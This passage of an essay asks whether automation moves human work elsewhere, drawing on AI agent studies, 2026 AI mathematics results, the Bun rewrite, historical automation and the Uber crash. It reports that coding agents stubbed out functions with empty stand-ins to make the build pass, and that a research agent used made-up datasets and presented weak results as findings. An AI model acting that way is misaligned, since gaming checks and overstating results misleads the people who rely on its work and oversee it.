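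On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12 percent it needed a password or other access. Better software could make more of the choices itself, but a more capable agent would still have to ask for passwords, because people withhold them to keep control.

Of the outside customers' tool calls, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a long job. Claude sometimes misclassified calls as involving a person, so these figures probably overstate human involvement during the run. But customers may also have had someone check the output later, where Anthropic could not see it.

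Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users still made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five per instruction from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for users at intermediate level or above. People who understand their problem can evidently hand over more of the work and still get what they wanted.

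The June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. It leaves out non-interactive use, which is where one would look for agents working alone and which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the most automated arrangement, in which one program continuously takes jobs from a queue and hands them to agents. The person steps in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception", so D would be zero for a run that succeeds.

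### Four hard cases from 2026

If automation always moves human work elsewhere, we should find that work behind even the most impressive AI results of 2026. Three of these are in mathematics, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the fourth is the rewrite of Bun, a large program that other software depends on.

| | Who chose the problem | Earlier human work | Steering during the run | Checking | Left for people |
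|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, from a famous list | Published research, and perhaps a rival team's ideas | None that is known | Proof-checking software | Understanding the proof, settling the credit |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, which supplied about 4,000 problems | Published research | Mostly a single prompt | Software, for about 45% | Refereeing the rest |
| Cohen–Lenstra | Cohen and Lenstra posed it, and DeepMind took it up | Partial results since 1971 | One mathematician, to an unknown extent | Proof-checking software | Understanding 261 pages |
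| Bun | Its creator | The old code and its tests | Its creator, on most of the 11 days | Tests, AI reviewers and its creator | Repairs, release and maintenance |

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification, which means rewriting a proof in a language that lets a simple program check every step. If this account is complete, the agents worked for 105 hours without human help and had bounded autonomy on one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

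The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been doing related work, partly with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. They say this work may have influenced OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result without receiving credit, as Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*. According to Ferreira (2026) in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, they claim that the Codex sessions influenced OpenAI's direction. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

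If Buckmaster is right, a vital part of the human work was hidden, unpaid and uncredited. Even if OpenAI is right, the agents relied on the human research that Awan (2026) emphasises in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*. But published research is a poor example of work that automation has moved. Mathematicians did it for their own reasons, and if using it means the agents did not work alone, then no human mathematician has either, since everyone who works on the problem uses it.

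Work moves most clearly after the proof is found. A mathematician who finds a proof usually understands it by the time it is finished, but when agents find it, understanding it becomes a separate job. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) noted that outside mathematicians would review the paper. Software had already checked the steps, so they did not need to look for a faulty one. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and learning why the proof works takes much longer. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter that, in Voss's summary, criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding.

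### 722 manuscripts and a single prompt

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A prompt can contain a clever idea for a proof, but most of these probably contained little beyond the problem, because coming up with ideas for 4,000 proofs would have been a huge research project in itself.

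This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that a person must always take part in the run at some point. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results, but the claim about initial strategies looks doubtful for most of these manuscripts.

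People did have to make sense of the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Two days later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI’s wall of proofs". The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, said about 45 percent of the papers had checkable proof code, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check by hand.

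Refereeing 400 papers is a real burden, especially for specialists who never asked for them, but it is far less work than writing them. At ten hours per paper, refereeing would take 4,000 hours. If a mathematician would have needed three months, or about 500 hours, to produce each of the 722 manuscripts, the writing would have taken 361,000 hours. These figures are guesses, but even if refereeing took twenty times as long, the bold version of the redistribution claim would still fail.

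### One mathematician and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. An object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For example, they predicted that the part of the class group associated with the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2 in a family of these systems called imaginary quadratic fields.

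DeepMind's agents proved this in December 2026, as 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the matching result for the prime 3 in 1971, and the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava later found a geometric explanation of it. For the prime 5, no one had even shown that the average stays below some limit. Cogentic, DeepMind's agent system, also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and they passed the check.

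Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the two papers to Cogentic. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the papers, the agents generated the arguments. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind.

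Pagano's contribution is hard to judge, and counting his hours wouldn't settle it. A mathematician might take a minute to tell the agents that one approach is hopeless and another looks promising, and save them weeks. Under the formula above, that minute would count for almost nothing. DeepMind could test how much he mattered by running the agents again without him, but one failure wouldn't prove much because they might succeed on the next attempt.

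### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) is the account of Bun's creator, who now works for Anthropic. Sumner was tired of crashes and memory leaks, and he wanted to move the code from a programming language called Zig to one called Rust, which rules out many of the mistakes that cause them. The work went roughly like this:

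1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote up a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from building.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed.
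5. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code into the main version.

Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. Early on, they kept undoing one another's work, so he had Claude rewrite their instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when the agents were told to get the code to build, some of them replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop it. But Gergely Orosz reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents fixed build errors from midnight until 11:30 am while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

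The agents could work alone that night because people had already specified what Bun should do. The old version contained 535,496 lines of code, and its tests made over a million checks. Orosz thinks a similar rewrite would need equally strong tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) objected that no human had read all of the new code. He argued that passing the tests does not show that the program handles errors or unusual conditions properly. Sumner says he read a lot of the code side by side with the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He could hardly have read it all, because the change added more than a million lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 1,000 hours, and 11 days contain only 264.

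Liu's worry was partly justified. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. In one, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always ran. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished product, so the instruction was lost too, and the tests missed it. But 19 faults is not many for a program of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

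The work after the merge took much longer than the rewrite. The team missed a series of release dates, starting on July 7 (Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*), and released the Rust version on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Meanwhile, proposed code changes piled up. Bun's bot had 1,277 open proposals on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27 (Lockwood, 2026, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*). Piirainen later found more than 5,000 open proposals from all contributors. In one month the bot had made 15,800 changes and Sumner 790.

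Some of this trouble may have little to do with agents. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that the quality of Bun's code horrified his team even when people were writing it. He created Zig, the language Bun left, so he is not a neutral judge. The pile of proposals could be work waiting for people, but Sumner has said that most of Bun's proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude", and other agents may review or discard them.

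People remained responsible no matter what the agents did. Sumner pressed the button that merged the code, and OpenAI had to withdraw its faulty manuscripts. Taking responsibility for a million lines takes no longer than taking it for ten, so people can keep this role even when nearly all their hours of work are gone.

Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. If he worked 16 hours a day for 11 days, he spent 176 hours. If the five people who signed the release announcement had done nothing but repair the new code for the full 14 weeks, they would have added 2,800 hours, bringing the total to about half his estimate. But they also built new features in that time. The bold version of the redistribution claim could hold only if other people did a lot of unseen repair work, or if Sumner's estimate is about double the true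 figure. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has some reason to overestimate what Claude saved, but a year for three engineers isn't an extravagant guess for half a million lines.

But nobody was going to spend those 6,000 hours. "We never would've done that," Sumner writes. Without the agents, the team would have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs one at a time. The agents saved a great deal of human work compared with a rewrite by hand, but they may have added some compared with what the team would otherwise have done that summer.

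## Does the human role ever disappear?

The modest and bold versions of the redistribution claim differ over how much human work remains after automation. Whether the claim always holds also depends on what kind of work has to remain. A weak version requires only that someone designed the machine, maintains it or benefits from it. Almost nothing could refute this. Even a factory that had run by itself for a century would satisfy it, because someone designed the factory. Mindell's remark that only a rock is truly autonomous is weak in this sense.

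The strong version is that machines cannot do a job well without skilled human judgement. Evidence can refute this claim, and its truth doesn't depend on how much work humans still do. If a fleet of a million robotaxis needed an expert to make one decision a year, the claim would be true of robotaxis even though nearly all the human work had gone.

Evidence for the weak version of the claim, that people have a role somewhere in an autonomous system, doesn't support the strong version, that the system needs human judgement while it operates. For example, engineers wrote the software that drives a Waymo car, but it doesn't follow that the car needs a person's judgement on a given trip across San Francisco.

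### The substitution myth

Around the time of the Second World War, researchers tried to list what people and machines each do best, so that designers could give each task to whichever suited it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "substitution myth" for the idea this suggests, that if a machine takes four of a person's ten tasks, the person simply has six left. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, studies of the myth conclude that automating part of a job can change the rest of it in complex ways, because people had adapted the tasks to one another. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) add in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that operators must now monitor the automation and coordinate with it, so they have new tasks instead of fewer.

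AT&T's slow replacement of its telephone operators shows how this happens. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T, the American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes part of the delay to how much else depended on the operator. Besides connecting calls, she timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. To replace her, AT&T needed new ways of doing these tasks, along with new handsets, telephone numbers and directories. Callers were also used to asking for exchanges by name, which a numeric dial couldn't handle until someone thought of adding letters to it.

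But some tasks can be automated with few changes elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Gross give the examples of washing machines and of robots that scan grocery shelves for missing stock. Even at AT&T, much of the new work had to be done only once, and the company's engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The substitution research is convincing that automation changes the remaining work, but it gives much less reason to think that the amount of work stays the same.

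### Lifts

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, tracked the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, some because people stopped wanting the service (boarding-house keepers) and some because the technology became obsolete (telegraph operators). Only one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

Operators of early lifts controlled the speed and direction by hand, stopped the car at each floor, and opened and closed the doors. Engineers automated this work in stages. An engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950. The operators' union counted 35,000 lift operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963.

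Some of the elevator operator's work moved to other people. Receptionists and security guards took over greeting visitors and directing them to the right office (ECN, 2019). Some passengers were afraid to ride alone, and a few new buildings put television cameras in the cars, so whoever watched the screens took over part of the operator's job of keeping passengers safe. Passengers began pressing buttons, but this was hardly extra work because they used to have to tell the operator which floor they wanted.

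Lifts also need mechanics. IBISWorld's *Elevator Installation & Service in the US* puts employment in that industry at 181,609 in 2025. Most of those jobs would exist even if lifts still had operators, because those lifts would need installing and repairing too. Only the extra work on automatic doors and controls counts as work that moved from operators to mechanics, and the total doesn't list it separately.

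Nobody, in the building or at a distance, now does the most skilled part of a lift operator's job, which was stopping a heavy car level with the floor. Designing and repairing lifts still takes skill, but for the ride itself, the strong claim that automation always moves human work elsewhere is false.

Bessen's finding that automation eliminated only one occupation in 60 years supports the redistribution claim less than it may seem to. An occupation survives in his count as long as a few people still do it, and fast-growing demand can preserve it even when machines do almost all the work on each unit. He mentions that machines took over 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of weavers increased because cheap cloth sold so well. Output must have grown more than fiftyfold for the number of weavers to rise.

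### Telephone exchanges

The number of American telephone operators rose from roughly 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930. By then, 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's Bell System had dials, but the network was growing so fast that it still needed more operators. National totals therefore hide the effect of automation. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) instead compares cities that switched to dialling at different times. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

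Callers now had to dial, which upset some of them, and AT&T taught them how through newspapers, radio, film previews and live demonstrations. Americans made more than 65 million calls a day in the 1920s, and if dialling took ten seconds, dialling them all would have taken about 180,000 hours a day, or the working day of about 23,000 people. The extra unpaid work was much smaller than this because callers no longer had to wait for an operator and tell her the number, and dialling may even have saved them time.

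Bessen doesn't count self-service as automation. When an airline installs a check-in kiosk, for example, travellers do what the ticket agent used to do, and the total amount of work may even increase. Dialling a telephone was partly self-service of this kind, but the switches also took over finding a path through the exchange and completing the circuit, which callers had never done.

The human role in connecting ordinary local calls ended, but operators remained for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These jobs needed more training and experience, so the remaining work became more skilled for a while, as the substitution research would lead us to expect. Later, this work shrank to almost nothing too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 46,420 telephone operators across all industries in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and a more recent BLS estimate is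 4,600. In the telecommunications industry, BLS counted 270 operators in 2025, alongside about 152,000 people who install and repair lines and equipment. Those technicians look after far more than telephone calls, so they are not all successors to the operators.

Ten years later, telephone operators whose cities had switched were less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Younger women found jobs at the same rate as before, many of them as secretaries or in food service. People sometimes mean this kind of job change when they say that automation moves work, but a woman who becomes a typist because the exchange isn't hiring is doing different work, and a machine is doing the telephone work she would have done.

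### Handwriting the software can't read

The US Postal Service still uses people to read addresses that its software can't. According to USPS's *Postal Operations*, the software sends an image to a remote encoding centre, where an operator called a keyer types the missing details, often starting from the part the software managed to read. The centre returns a barcode, and machines sort the item from then on.

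| Year | Centres | Images sent to people | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | No figure |
| 2006 | 12 | No figure | No figure |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | More than 1,600 |
| 2021 | 1 | About 1.7 billion | No figure |
| 2024 | 1 | About 840 million | More than 730 |

The figures for 1997 and 2015 come from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), those for 2006 from USPS, and those for 2024 from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. The totals for 2021 and 2024 are daily averages multiplied by 365, and the 2021 average comes from NALC, the letter carriers' union.

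People handled about 96 percent fewer images in 2024 than in 1997. Some of this is because Americans send fewer handwritten letters, so a fairer measure is the human time per item:

human seconds per item = share of items that a person reads × seconds per image

A keyer gets through around 900 images an hour, according to USPS, or one every four seconds. In the 1990s, machines could read fewer than half of addresses. If keyers handled all the others, people spent more than two seconds on the average item. Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* reports that about 75,000 of the three million items that arrive each day at the Salt Lake City sorting plant now need a person. That is 2.5 percent, or an average of a tenth of a second of human work per item. If machines can read about 99 percent of addresses, as the Postal Service itself estimates, the average is 0.04 seconds.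 Human time per item has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 20 and 50.

The keyers haven't become much faster. They handled about 1.25 million images per employee in 2015 and 1.15 million in 2024. Nearly all the saving came from software that sent them fewer images.

The human role has shrunk greatly but has not ended. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, people expected it to operate for ten years, but it celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. It has also taken on other jobs, such as processing customs declarations and tagging images for AI, and the tagging may help software take over more of the reading. With fewer people doing the work, each one is harder to do without. "If we go down, it affects the whole country," said the manager, Barbara Batin, after hers became the last centre.

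Whether the strong version is true here depends on what counts as doing the work well. The Postal Service could close the centre now if it were willing to return every illegible item to the sender. It evidently isn't, so perhaps one item in a hundred still needs a person's judgement.

### Does the pattern extend to AI?

Lifts, exchanges and sorting machines all did narrow jobs. They couldn't repair themselves, design their successors or deal with angry customers, so people did that work. An AI system that can also supervise, repair and design might take over this leftover work. Waymo's software, for example, took over the job of confirming that a car may cross at a dark traffic light, which had existed only because of automation. The earlier machines are therefore weak evidence about an AI system that doesn't share their limits.

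Historical precedents still deserve some weight. In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues combined almost two centuries of technology measures with census data and found that 20th-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that need more education and pay more. People kept moving to work that machines couldn't do. Forecasts of complete automation have also been wrong before. Bessen recalls that Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers in 2013 and judged 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, fully automatable with the technology of the day. Three years later, none had been completely automated.

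The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group defines this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers if it could have only one of them. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

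Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast. They then extended several trends, most of which reached the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

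These forecasts rest on an uncertain starting point, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The AI Futures Project's dates also move a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. But the group does check its own record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At the revised pace, the progress they predicted would take about a third longer.

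On the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. For instance, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, new drugs will still need clinical trials that take years. This is a good reason to expect slow effects but a poor argument for the strong version, because the delay can come from waiting for patients' bodies to respond to a drug, which takes time whoever exercises the judgement.

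The two groups disagree more directly about AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as the mathematics results of 2026, and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment based on two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each paper's central question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

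The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested promising ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and it finished with more than half its budget for model use unspent. The agent was told to get AI reviews of its drafts, and these picked up many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but it couldn't work out what to do about them and mostly added caveats.

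Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults look too basic for bias to explain the rejections, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions.

Kirgis and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's model. In the median run that fits METR's estimate, AI matches a median human researcher's taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth doing, by September 2026, a month after the results were published. The results and the model could both be right if Anthropic's internal models are much better than Opus 4.8, or if taste in choosing quick experiments is easier to acquire than the judgement to run a week-long project. Otherwise, the model overestimates AI's research taste. The experiment supports the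 strong version for open-ended research in mid-2026, but it can't show that it will hold for the next generation of models.

### Power, chips and hands

Even an AI that could do all white-collar work would depend on physical work, such as running power stations, replacing failed parts in data centres, operating chip factories and mining materials. For this to happen without people, robots would have to do all of it and also build and repair more robots.

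Suppose a robot can do h hours of work before it wears out. Replacing it takes k hours of work, including repairs during its life and its share of the work in mines, factories and power stations. If people must do a fraction p of that work, then:

human hours per robot = p × k

A robot workforce can sustain itself without people only if people do none of the work of replacing robots and replacing a robot takes fewer hours of work than the robot does in its life. In an invented example, a robot works 20,000 hours over its life and replacing it takes 5,000 hours of work. If people do 10 percent of the replacement work, each robot needs 500 human hours over its life. At 1 percent it needs 50, or nine seconds of human work for every hour the robot works.

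Whether people do 1 percent of the work or none hardly matters for employment, but it matters a great deal for whether AI could carry on without them, as long as that 1 percent includes something essential. If only people could align the mirrors in a machine that makes chips, the whole system would eventually stop without them, although chips already running could keep going until they failed or the power ran out.

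Today's robots seem far from this, judging by the laboratory humanoid's long repairs and Tesla's trouble with its robot's hands. The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work doesn't show how quickly robots will improve. AI researchers could speed up robot design, but someone would still have to build the factories and wait to see which parts wear out.

If AI masters office work before robots master physical work, the human role could survive while the strong version fails. An AI might guide a technician through an earpiece, telling her which panel to open and which cable to replace. People would still have plenty to do, but the AI would make the decisions. The strong version would then hold only for jobs that depend on manual skill, such as being able to feel that a bolt is about to shear.

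### What would refute the strong version?

A single impressive result wouldn't be enough to show that an AI had worked without people, because people may have helped in ways nobody recorded. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that almost every published test of agents on real-world tasks lacks at least one basic safeguard, such as a record of human interventions or public logs. A convincing test would have those safeguards, and its organisers would report every attempt, including failures.

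One test for research would be to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on a few dozen unpublished papers and have experts grade the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. If the agents' papers did as well as the originals, the strong version would be false for research projects of about that size.

For routine work, a company could randomly assign tasks either to an agent alone or to the same agent with a skilled supervisor. If the supervisor made no difference to the results, her judgement wasn't necessary. But she may be there for rare emergencies. If a system completes n tasks without a serious failure, the company can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an unsupervised agent fails seriously less than once in 10,000 tasks, the company would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a serious failure. The tasks would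 also have to include unusual conditions. For example, Waymo's cars had coped with many smaller power failures before the one that overwhelmed its staff.

The AI Futures Project's definition suggests a more direct test for AI companies. A company could keep its human researchers out of part of its research for six months and see whether progress slowed. If progress didn't slow, skilled human judgement would no longer be necessary for some of the most demanding work people do. The company might still keep its researchers because the law required it or because its managers wanted people to understand what the AI was building, but it wouldn't need them to maintain the pace of that part of the research.

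## How well can people do the work that automation leaves them?

Where a human role survives automation, it often consists of human oversight, which means monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping a machine's actions. Companies that keep a person for this purpose assume that she can do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that assumption more than forty years ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument has four steps:

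1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate everything they can.
2. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. Controlling the process every day was how the operator stayed skilled, so the skill fades.
4. The operator takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual from someone who now has less.

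An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may handle the controls like a beginner, and may also know too little about what the plant is doing when he has to take over. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

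Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to faults, but someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

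Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point about military automation, which buyers often expect to reduce the need for training.

Her argument applies most strongly where failures are rare and the machine can't simply stop. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is easy and cheap, and acknowledged that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience. Waymo's remote assistants answer requests throughout their shifts, so they should stay in practice for ordinary ones, but they get much less practice with a citywide power failure.

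Researchers have names for several of these problems. People tend to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them, when they stop acting and only receive information. For example, a driver may look up from her phone and not know where the nearest lorry is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when a driver follows her satnav past a "road closed" sign. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine, usually because it has rarely failed.

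### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

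| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent, and held off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms, and to give the operator time to take control. If the hardest braking they allowed could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe. The design therefore depended on Vasquez in an emergency.

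The driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Records from her phone showed that it had been streaming video the whole time. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had made her job harder and had removed several protections that could have helped if she failed at it. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that with those systems on, the car might have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

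The crash doesn't fit every part of Bainbridge's account. Vasquez had been driving for only about 19 minutes, which is within the half-hour limit on attention, and the video had been playing from the start. Complacency explains her distraction better than that limit does. Uber's fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A company should therefore expect such behaviour, although complacency doesn't make streaming a television programme at the wheel unavoidable.

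### Who took the blame?

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber criminally. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

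Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible for an action she had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

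Vasquez only partly fits this description. In the final seconds she had more control than anyone else because only she could have braked, so holding her responsible for not watching was not a mistake. But she had no control over the removal of the second operator, the disabled braking or the unwatched recordings. Prosecutors charged only her, so the criminal court heard only part of the case.

Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work phone that had a messaging app Uber employees used, while the show played on a different phone. If so, Uber would bear more of the blame. The NTSB's account indicates she was looking at her personal phone. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide between the two versions.

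Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars until December 2018 and withdrew them from Arizona, where the governor had barred it from continuing its tests.

### Three crews and one faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did so when a sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

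Two of these planes crashed after a sensor on each gave false readings. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 and killed 157.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act at once to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

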